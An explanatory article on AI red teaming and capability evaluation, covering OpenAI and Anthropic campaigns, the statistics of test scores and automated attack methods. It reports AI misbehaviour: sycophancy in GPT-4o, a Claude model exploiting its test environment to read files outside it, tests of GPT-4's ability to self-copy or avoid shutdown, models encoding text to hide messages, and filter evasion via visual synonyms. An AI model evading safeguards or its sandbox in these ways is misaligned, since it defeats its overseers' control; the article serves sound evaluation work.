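# Red teaming and quantitative capability evaluation of AI models

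## What red teaming and capability evaluation each set out to find

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for danger before release, mainly in two ways. In red teaming, people try to make a model behave badly, or to bring out a dangerous ability, so that they can report it. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model a fixed set of tasks and apply a scoring rule to measure what it can do. Most of these models are large language models, which have learned from huge quantities of text to answer written requests, called prompts, and which increasingly carry out work on a computer too.

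OpenAI drew a similar line when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The card divided OpenAI's evaluations into qualitative ones, which included red teaming, and quantitative ones. From August 2022 OpenAI recruited outside specialists in fields such as chemistry or computer security for what it called expert red teaming, which it warned was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". For the quantitative evaluations, its staff built sets of prompts to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm and illicit advice. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human reviewers then decided which answers contained the unwanted material. From these results OpenAI could work out how likely each category was and compare the likelihoods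 across successive versions of GPT-4 and between models.

OpenAI's qualitative and quantitative evaluations of GPT-4 do not correspond exactly to red teaming and capability evaluation. The quantitative safety tests measured how readily the model produced forbidden content, which is a matter of behavior rather than ability. OpenAI reported ability scores elsewhere in the same report, based on about thirty exams and contests written for people. On a simulated US bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the top tenth of human candidates.

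The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military formally used the name as early as the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union in simulations. By the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams assessing the security of classified computer systems. The practice spread from there through the computer-security industry, where a red team attacks an organisation's network with its permission and reports the weak points. AI developers took the term from that industry.

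### Three questions under one name

AI red teamers may want to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold, whereas a red team that attacks a computer network mostly wants to know whether it can get in.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". In a harmless example from 2023, OpenAI showed GPT-4 a picture of a smartphone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port and asked what was funny about it. The model explained the joke, so it could interpret at least that picture.

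A tendency, or propensity, is what a model does when nothing stops it from doing otherwise. OpenAI noted in the system card that language models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer back to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Such a model may be quite able to disagree, but what matters is how often it does. The same glossary defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

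Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusals learned in training, filters and monitoring. An input that gets around them is called a jailbreak. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an October 2023 article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives an example from the hacker conference DEF CON. In August 2023, thousands of people at the conference signed up to test eight language models, and one challenge was to coax a model into exposing a fake credit card number. Repeating a number takes no skill worth measuring, so the challenge tested the model's restrictions against someone determined to get past them.

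Testers who confuse what a model can do with what its safeguards allow can easily draw the wrong conclusion. A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it, so a refusal is poor evidence of inability. A tester who gets past the refusal has found a weakness in the safeguards, but must check that the answer is correct before concluding anything about ability. For this reason, some evaluators use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the trained refusals, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records. Evaluators can use these versions to study what the model knows, but they have to test separately how well the public version resists attack.

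### One finding, and a score

If a red teamer gets the card number out of the model and can do it again, the claim that the model never reveals the number is false, even if many people tried and failed before. But the finding doesn't show how often the failure would occur in ordinary use, because the tester chose prompts that looked likely to work and may have tried for a minute or for a week.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses this point as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change the odds between two hypotheses. Here, one hypothesis is that some method of questioning can make a model produce a certain harmful output, and the other is that no method can. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 1/ε, or by fifty if the false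 alarm rate is one in fifty. When the output is rare, a test that finds nothing barely changes the odds, because most tests would miss the output even if the model could produce it. The calculation depends on verification, because a fluent answer that an expert would recognise as wrong is a false alarm, and careless testing makes ε large.

A score is an estimate of a frequency. If a model fails on 20 of 400 tasks, its failure rate on tasks of that kind is probably near 5%. When a test finds no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers, p, may still be above zero. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with finding none. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set called AdvBench, that rate is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer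 in 174. A model whose true rate was one in a thousand would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to those 520 prompts. To bring that chance below 5%, testers would need about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the true rate were one in ten thousand.

A clean score can still be informative. Kaur compares two further hypotheses, one that the harm rate is p and one that it is half of p. If p is 0.1%, a clean run of 520 prompts barely changes the odds on the riskier hypothesis, multiplying them by 0.77, while exactly one harmful answer multiplies them by 1.54. If p is 1%, a clean run multiplies the odds by about 0.07. Even one harmful answer then counts in the model's favour, because the riskier hypothesis predicts about five. A clean run is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful answer when p is above roughly 0.13%. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, describes the mathematics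 as elementary and the harm rates as assumptions. Real test sets also contain many near-duplicates, so 520 prompts carry less information than 520 independent ones would. Even so, a test of ordinary size can tell a developer a good deal about common failures but very little about rare ones.

A second limit, which adding more prompts does not remove, is that a score estimates a frequency only for the kinds of task in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may well be closer to what attackers write, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to check this against. Capability tests have the same weakness. CSET's explainer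 on safety evaluations compares a model that does well on a benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models) to a student who aces an exam but can't apply the subject anywhere else.

Neither method can prove that a danger is absent. A red team covers only what its members think of trying, and Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) therefore argues against treating the exercise as a seal of approval. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current practice also tends to favour risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused public controversy. The worst behaviour that any assessment finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst that the model might do, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states. Its example is a tendency: in April 2025 OpenAI's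 evaluations reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which then affirmed some users in unhealthy behaviour. Some developers now write that they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, which is a weaker statement than that the ability is present. This weaker statement matters a great deal once a company has set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger protections.

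### The dispute over the term

People in the field use these terms more loosely than the distinctions imply. In December 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI testing with participants from universities, government and companies. It reported that the boundary between red teaming and capability elicitation was particularly unclear, with the two terms "often used interchangeably" (CSET, 2025). Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability on a test. The participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, in which the tester plays the attacker, but CSET noted that some red teamers and researchers think the term now also covers safety testing in which nobody imitates an adversary.

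Majumdar and colleagues are among those who reject the narrow reading. They see red teaming as a collaborative exercise in critical thinking that should begin before the model is built and include managers and lawyers. They object to "gotcha" hunts for flaws in a finished product. Two years earlier, CSET had made nearly the opposite complaint, that AI developers had lost the adversarial core of red teaming. CSET argued that prompting a chatbot into misbehaviour is more like stress testing software, and that a definition limited to this leaves out real attacks, such as stealing the model. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote to the GPT-4 system card. It said it was working towards clearer terminology, partly to avoid "false assurances", but kept "red team" because it had used the term with its collaborators. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the spelling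 of the term was also still unsettled at the end of 2024.

The definition of red teaming can affect what developers test. A US executive order, since rescinded, obliged some developers to share the results of their red-team safety tests. A developer could have met a requirement in those terms by trying to break a chatbot's restrictions, without testing what the model could do once they were gone. More detailed reporting would help more than a better definition. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions for anyone planning an exercise, including which system the testers will examine, which vulnerability they are looking for, what counts as success, and what the threat model is (who might cause which harm with the model, by what steps and with what resources). In *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners, who agreed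 that reports should set out the threat model, the details of the method, the harms that testers elicited, and the information developers need to fix the problems. The same study found that reporting remains inconsistent, so readers of a system card often cannot tell which kind of red teaming it describes.

OpenAI's 2023 distinction between qualitative and quantitative testing has also become less clear. Red teaming traditionally gave developers descriptions of weaknesses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that it now increasingly gives them attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts as successful. They add that changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models.

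Scores for ability also depend on judgement. To test GPT-4, OpenAI's staff chose the exams, wrote separate prompts for multiple-choice and free-response questions, and had the answers graded against a rubric for each exam. Some of the questions had appeared in the model's training data, so the staff also ran a version of each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Other reasonable choices would have produced somewhat different scores. Tests for danger require more judgement because nobody can measure the harm itself. A test of biological risk cannot include a biological attack, so its designers measure a stand-in, such as whether the model supplies correct technical information or shortens the time a person needs to plan. They then have to decide how much a result on the stand-in reveals about the risk.

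## How an expert red-teaming campaign works, and what it misses

OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major releases since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans these campaigns and uses the results. Most of the important decisions come before testing starts, and they limit what the testers can find.

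### From a question to a recorded finding

Planners first try to draw up a threat model for each area of testing. In the natural sciences, they ask what the model can do and whether that changes the risk, for example by making a dangerous task cheaper or reducing the expertise it takes. For violence and self-harm, they mainly ask whether the model refuses. OpenAI's staff usually pick the first areas because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. Ahmad and colleagues see the most value in human testers where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody knows the new system well enough to say what a good benchmark would measure.

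Threat modelling can itself require experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to prepare for models more capable in biology than Astra. The participants helped OpenAI decide which obstacles to a biological attack a future model might remove, and which tests would detect this.

Companies then recruit testers whose expertise fits the threat models. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, computer security and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, it had a greater need for people who understood misleading or biased images. Companies can also use academic groups, red-teaming firms or members of the public who compete for prizes. Depending on the product, the testers' languages, age and country may matter as much as their profession.

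The planners must also decide which version of the model the testers get. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

| Version | What testers can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage, and which new risks it may bring | How the released product will behave; its full ability, since such a version is hard to use |
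| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold; abilities that later training has added | How safe the released product will be |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether filters and similar measures hold | How well the company detects misuse and acts on it |
| After release | How the whole product stands up, including enforcement against users | Nothing about the product itself, but users already have it |

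When testers measure danger using an early snapshot without safeguards, the model can look less capable than it is, because it often has not had the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. A helpful-only version, also without safeguards but trained to follow instructions, largely avoids this problem. Early testing can also produce outdated findings, because the developer may have changed the model by the time they arrive.

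Some testers need more than any of these versions provides. In a joint project on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy guidance. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and it switched off selected safeguards. With one safeguard off, a tester can see whether the next one stops an attack, which is hard to tell from outside when the product declines to answer.

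The instructions describe the model, its known limits, its existing safeguards and the priority risks. Testers looking for unknown risks often get open-ended instructions, while others work through specified threat models and report in a fixed format. Testing also depends on the interface. Testers with API access can send prompts by script, while those using the consumer product see what an ordinary user would see. OpenAI also has platforms that show several answers to the same prompt side by side.

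For each finding, testers usually record the prompts and answers, the category of harm, a risk level (often just low, medium or high) and their reasons for the rating, which let a second person question it. This format suits a single bad answer better than a long task in which the model uses other software, and Ahmad and colleagues expect that documentation will have to change as models do more such tasks.

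OpenAI's staff then decide whether each finding breaks one of the company's policies. If no policy covers it, they must decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour they want from the model. The testers may disagree with them about what is acceptable. Some findings later become the basis for automated tests.

### What the early campaigns found

One of the first large campaigns against language models used crowdworkers instead of specialists. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, then at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic, the developer that ran the study, published the resulting 38,961 attacks.

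The assistant ran on models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Each size came in four types:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant;
- a prompted model, with fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote sixteen replies and showed the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful;
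- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high ratings from the same scoring model.

Anthropic trained the scoring model on the workers' choices between replies. To do so, it directed 17,739 of the attacks, almost half, at the largest prompted model.

By the scoring model's ratings, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other types. Rejection sampling gave the most protection overall, though often because the model answered evasively. The RLHF result needs some caution because Anthropic had trained those models to do well on the same score it used to judge them, and the workers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend with size.

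In earlier tests with fixed prompts, Anthropic had found that its models were less toxic when given the example conversations, especially the larger models. But the crowdworkers found these prompted models no harder to attack than the plain ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than people who could adapt to the model's answers. A developer who had relied on the fixed test would have overestimated how much the example conversations protected the model.

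The study also measured how far people agree on what a successful attack is. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 transcripts, half from the largest prompted model and half from the largest RLHF model, on the scale that the attackers had used. Ganguli and colleagues then calculated Fleiss's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of raters, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.32 for the three reviewers and the original attacker, so they reached about a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. When the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Anthropic had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Still, a count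 of successful attacks from this study would depend a good deal on whose ratings were used.

OpenAI's campaign for GPT-4 began in the same month that Anthropic published its study. It relied on more than fifty specialists in fields including chemistry, computer security, biological and nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare. They worked in several rounds, on early versions with few safeguards and on later ones as OpenAI added protections.

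The GPT-4 system card gives their main findings. In chemistry and biology, the model could shorten research by producing public but hard-to-find information, though its answers were often wrong, impractical or too vague. It could draft deceptive emails and explain some software flaws, but it was no better than existing tools at finding new ones. When one tester connected it to chemistry databases and search tools, it found purchasable alternatives to a given compound. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers unexpectedly found GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could disguise a message for another to read.

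The non-profit Alignment Research Center examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. It concluded from preliminary experiments that the model was ineffective at these tasks. But the centre could not train the model further for them, and it did not have access to the final version, which OpenAI said was better in some relevant ways.

Anthropic's next major project was narrower. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports six months of work on biological weapons, including more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts. They began by defining which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to matter. The last point is important because an attacker usually needs a long chain of correct answers, so one alarming paragraph is of little use. The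 experts learned to question and jailbreak the model through a secure interface, without the monitoring and enforcement applied to public users.

Anthropic concluded that its models could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were rare in most of the areas studied but more common in others, and larger models did better. It judged that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with the internet alone. It thought this effect was probably small but growing, with serious risk possible within two to three years. It also reported that output filters and changes in training reduced the danger. Anthropic withheld the details as highly sensitive, including which areas were worrying, so outsiders could not check its conclusions.

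The comparison with the internet also rested on judgement. In the same post, Anthropic listed an experiment comparing the model with a search engine as important future work. Its forecast has proved reasonably accurate, at least in the company's own view. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

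While testing GPT-4o, which can listen and speak, OpenAI's testers found a failure that nobody had written a test for. During spoken conversations, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A test of written answers could not have caught this, and a designer would have had to imagine the failure before writing a test for it. Ahmad and colleagues connect it with fraud and impersonation, but it was also a defect, since the model was supposed to use only a few preset voices. OpenAI added protections and built a test that detects departures from those voices.

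### Expert testing in autumn 2026

Developers now have several separate groups do the work that the GPT-4 experts did together. OpenAI uses "red teaming" for attacks on particular safeguards. It calls the other part of the work "expert probing", in which specialists question a model, sometimes a helpful-only one, and judge its abilities in a survey.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, show how the division works. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards. It ran scored tests and also examined answers by hand. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It still gave substantive answers to about one in six of these requests. When SecureBio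 tested the older model, though, it noted that such answers vary a good deal in risk.

Four private firms looked for jailbreaks with what OpenAI calls grey-box access, which showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to draw out behaviour that the company's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that drew out help with attacking software. The company says it has put mitigations in place. The four firms' results are therefore weak evidence about whether jailbreaks existed, and better evidence of how hard they were to find with the access those firms had.

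OpenAI's own security experts had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory. They could supervise for safety and check results, but could not offer ideas, so the test measured what the model can do alone. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the real product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from limited access. A skilled attacker guiding the model might well do better, and OpenAI acknowledges that most such work today involves human guidance.

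Anthropic still runs most of its tests itself. For the two Claude models released on 1 September 2026, it gave outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. People observed this failure during other testing, as with GPT-4o's voice.

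### What a campaign misses

A campaign depends first on who takes part. In the crowdworker study, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced 80% of the attacks. Some of them, who were paid by the task, reused a template to get insults about one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues checked that the most prolific workers had not distorted their main results, but this check could not reveal attacks that nobody tried. For example, no worker asked for a malicious program, although the models had learned some computer code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, got harmful answers by asking the model to play a wicked character, a method that does not appear in the published attacks.

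Specialists bring their own biases. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that its experts mostly had higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also acknowledged that the way it selected them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worry about.

Two campaigns against one model can also reach different results. A model's output is partly random, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. This is one reason Ganguli and colleagues showed two replies at each turn. If an attack has a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply, two independent replies raise the chance of seeing one to 19%. The set-up also matters. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI without access to the public internet. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. OpenAI's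 experts allowed web access and up to 64 helper copies of the model, and they did see such attacks. The results don't contradict each other, because the targets also differed, but a reader who had seen only Irregular's results would think Astra considerably less dangerous.

Many campaigns test a model apart from the product around it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in the model, despite decades of broader practice in computer security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes the purpose of red teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems. This matters because tools can give a model new capabilities, as chemistry tools did for GPT-4, and filters can make the product safer than the bare model. Assessing the danger to the public therefore requires testing the model with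 the tools and filters the public will get, and that combination often isn't ready until shortly before release.

Expert campaigns are also expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues doubt that smaller organisations can run them at scale. Crowdwork is much cheaper. Anthropic paid most of its workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and at that rate all 38,961 attacks would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages. By contrast, Anthropic estimated in 2023 that a serious study of one dangerous field needs more than 100 hours of joint work by subject specialists and people who know the models. The work can also be hard on testers, who have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. Ganguli and colleagues warned their workers beforehand, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and found that most enjoyed the task. Even a well-staffed government tester can run short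 of time. UK AISI did not complete its tests of how well monitors could follow Astra on longer tasks, and OpenAI reports that limited time reduced the depth of the analysis.

The results go out of date quickly. A developer may fix a reported weakness before release, or a later version may bring it back. OpenAI partly addresses this by retrying old jailbreaks on each new model. Changes in how people use a model are harder to address. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the system card about always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day gives both users and attackers opportunities that a single conversation does not.

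A more basic difficulty is the shortage of people who can judge the answers. When workers for Ganguli and colleagues asked about weapons and illegal drugs in 2022, nobody could be sure that they knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one that sounded confident. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by hiring experts. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve, people will need more and more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, 36 experts recruited by SecureBio averaged 22.1%, whereas Astra scored 55.8%. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so those experts may still be able to recognise a bad answer, but that advantage is shrinking. In one biosecurity test, Astra's answer was the first SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's expert reviewers had doubts about the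 answer's efficiency and reliability, and could not say whether it would work in practice.

This problem is smaller in computer security, because an attack on software either works or doesn't. The experts in OpenAI's browser test could check by asking for a second attempt on the official release. In biology, the equivalent check might require a laboratory experiment that nobody should perform. Developers therefore have the fewest other ways to verify an answer in biology, where expert judgement is also scarcest.

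### The charge of "security theater"

In their survey of the field, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and his colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", or protection mainly for show. Their complaint was about vague public claims. They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively internally, and thought the term could be useful as a broad label for efforts to reduce harm.

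Ahmad and colleagues cite this criticism and largely accept it. They write that red teaming is "not a panacea" and that developers should use it alongside automated attacks, benchmarks, outside assessments and research on how AI affects society. The cases partly support this view. Human testers found that GPT-4o imitated voices, and showed that Anthropic's prompted models were weaker than a fixed test had suggested. Red teaming is more than theatre when it finds such problems and leads to repairs.

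The reply is less convincing where a company uses a campaign to reassure the public. The developer chooses the questions, the testers and the version of the model, and decides which findings to publish. Outside testers bring some independence, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, but many depend on the developer for access and future work. OpenAI describes its long relationships with Astra's four red-teaming firms as an advantage, since the testers know its safeguards well, but those relationships also give the firms a reason to stay on good terms with their client. Ahmad and colleagues say that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding developers to account for the risks it uncovers, but in the process they describe, OpenAI judges the findings against its own policies.

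## Turning red-team findings into repeatable tests

Expert red-team campaigns are expensive and their results go out of date quickly, so developers turn some of the findings into automated tests that they can rerun whenever the model changes. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams without such tests tend to notice problems only after release, when fixing one fault creates others.

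### From a bad answer to a scored set

Once staff have decided which findings break a company policy, they work out what kind of mistake each one is. A single prompt makes a poor test because a developer can train the model to handle that prompt without fixing the underlying weakness. A better test covers the failure mode, a recognisable way the model goes wrong. Ahmad and colleagues give an example from DALL-E 2. Testers got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures by using visual synonyms, which are innocent descriptions of things that look like what the filter blocks. This failure mode covers many prompts that nobody had tried, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

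OpenAI built scored tests for DALL-E 3 after open-ended red teaming exposed gaps around misleading images, jailbreaks for sexual content, and pictures of self-harm. In some of these areas, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. When a user requests an image, a language model writes the prompt that DALL-E 3 receives. OpenAI gave each test prompt to this language model, and a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether the model had refused or had rewritten the prompt enough to satisfy the policy.

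Such a test takes little work because nobody has to look at any pictures. But it checks only the written request, so it would miss an innocent-looking request that leads DALL-E 3 to draw something forbidden, which is how visual synonyms worked. GPT-4 also helped write the prompts and grade the results. A euphemism that GPT-4 did not recognize would probably be missing from the prompts, and the grader might overlook it if it did appear.

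Other findings lead to a new measurement. The encoding that testers had noticed in GPT-4 was an ability rather than a bad answer that could be varied, so OpenAI built evaluations in which GPT-4 encrypted or compressed a passage and another model tried to recover it. Scoring takes little judgement, since the recovered text can be compared with the original. Red-team data can also improve existing ability tests. GPT-4o's testers spoke in many voices and accents, and OpenAI used that variety to check the model's refusals and its performance on standard benchmarks across different speakers.

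Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes much the same loop. Subject specialists write down a threat model and then probe the AI model without a fixed plan. As they come to understand the problem, they standardise their inputs. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations, and the testing becomes automatic. Anthropic had used this approach for national-security risks and election integrity. The standardising stage deserves more attention than it usually gets, because any fault in an expert's prompt, such as ambiguity about what the user wants, carries over into its variations.

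A repeatable test also needs a written grading rule. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers seeking its grants to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful answers. When a model applies the rule, people need to check its verdicts. For *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, two researchers from outside the project labelled 100 sampled cases for each of two automated judgements, without seeing the model's labels.

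Checking an automated grader against human raters assumes that the raters agree. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from AI models and agreed poorly, because their clinical approaches variously prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. No automated grader could have matched all three. When experts disagree in this way, a developer has to choose whose standard to apply and disclose that choice.

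Once the set and the grader exist, the developer reruns them on each new version. Over time, the set becomes less able to distinguish one model from the next. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time to single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. With scores this high, the test can still detect a decline but has little room to show improvement. Anthropic included new, harder tests of its safeguards in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

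### Letting a model do the searching

In automated red teaming, a model also does the attacking. It proposes an input, the model under test answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model uses the score to choose its next input, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Ahmad and colleagues cite *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022), in which one language model attacks another, as an example of progress with such methods.

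OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. The way attackers are rewarded largely explains both problems. A slightly altered copy of a successful attack will usually succeed too, whereas most untried ideas fail. Rewarding only success therefore encourages near-copies, while rewarding only novelty encourages new attacks whether or not they work.

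In November 2024, OpenAI described a method that rewarded attacks for being both effective and diverse. One model first brainstormed a list of goals, such as eliciting different kinds of illicit advice. OpenAI then trained a separate model to write attacks that achieved these goals. The attacker's reward combined the output of OpenAI's content filters, a rule written for the specific goal, and a bonus for being unlike earlier attacks. The goal-specific rule presumably kept the attacker from being rewarded for causing a different, easier failure. OpenAI reported that the attacks were more diverse and still effective.

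Developers use red-team findings for training as well as testing. In the cycle Anthropic described in 2024, one model generates attacks, the company trains another model on them to make it more robust, and the process repeats. A developer that does this needs to keep some attacks out of training and use them for testing. Otherwise, a good score may show only that the model has learned the specific attacks in the test.

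Tools from 2025 and 2026 test models over whole conversations. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditing model can converse with the tested model for 30 turns and give it simulated tools. Anthropic released another tool, Bloom, in December 2025, with benchmarks for four behaviours: sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and bias in the model's own favour. Medical safety was not on that list, so *Three Behavioral Evals on Claude's Medical Safety* introduced three tests for it on the same pattern. Automation made testing faster, but people still had to decide which behaviours to test for.

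A search can also exploit flaws in the test. If an attacking model plays a customer and is rewarded when the AI agent fails to help, it can earn the reward by changing the customer's goal mid-conversation. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) tries to prevent this with a second model that rejects invalid conversations. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Attacks found by searching against one model can also work poorly on another. In the same paper, instructions tuned against two smaller models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in a retail task. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been more robust, or it may have had different weaknesses. Testers would have to repeat the search on GPT-5.6 Sol to find out which.

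### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Looking for failures and estimating how often they happen are different tasks, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, put the difference in two definitions:

S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx  and  X_λ = {x : f(x) ≥ λ}

Here f(x) is how badly the model does on input x. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. p(x) is how common each input is in the population the tester cares about, so S is the average of f over that population. X_λ is the set of inputs for which f(x) is at least a chosen threshold λ. Only the definition of S uses p, so a tester must account for how common each input is when estimating a failure rate but not when searching for failures.

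Suppose that role-play makes up 1% of conversations with a chatbot, and that the chatbot fails in 40% of role-play conversations and 0.1% of other conversations. Its overall failure rate in use is about 0.5%. A red team that discovers the weakness and fills a test set with role-play will measure a failure rate of 40%, eighty times the overall rate. If the developer then cuts the role-play failure rate to 4%, the failure rate on the test set falls tenfold, but the overall rate in use falls only to about 0.14%. The test set is still useful for showing that the repair worked.

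Weighting can correct for a biased sample only if the probability of selecting each input is known. When the search picks input x with probability q(x), and x occurs in the population with probability p(x), weighting each result by p(x)/q(x) recovers the average over the population. For human red teaming, q is unknown because nobody knows how likely a particular expert was to think of a particular prompt. The correction also fails for inputs that the search could never have reached, even if they are common in use.

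The population p is often unknown too, since only the developers see how people use their products. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, published a test of how 77 variants of AI models respond to users in a mental health crisis. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude to make them more realistic. Newer models did much better with users in obvious crisis but sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide.

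ProEval, from Google DeepMind, is an attempt to search for failures and estimate performance with one method. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for each untested input and how uncertain that prediction is. The Gaussian process learns from earlier models' results which inputs are similar. For example, if past models tended to fail the same two questions, a new model's failure on one raises the predicted chance that it will fail the other.

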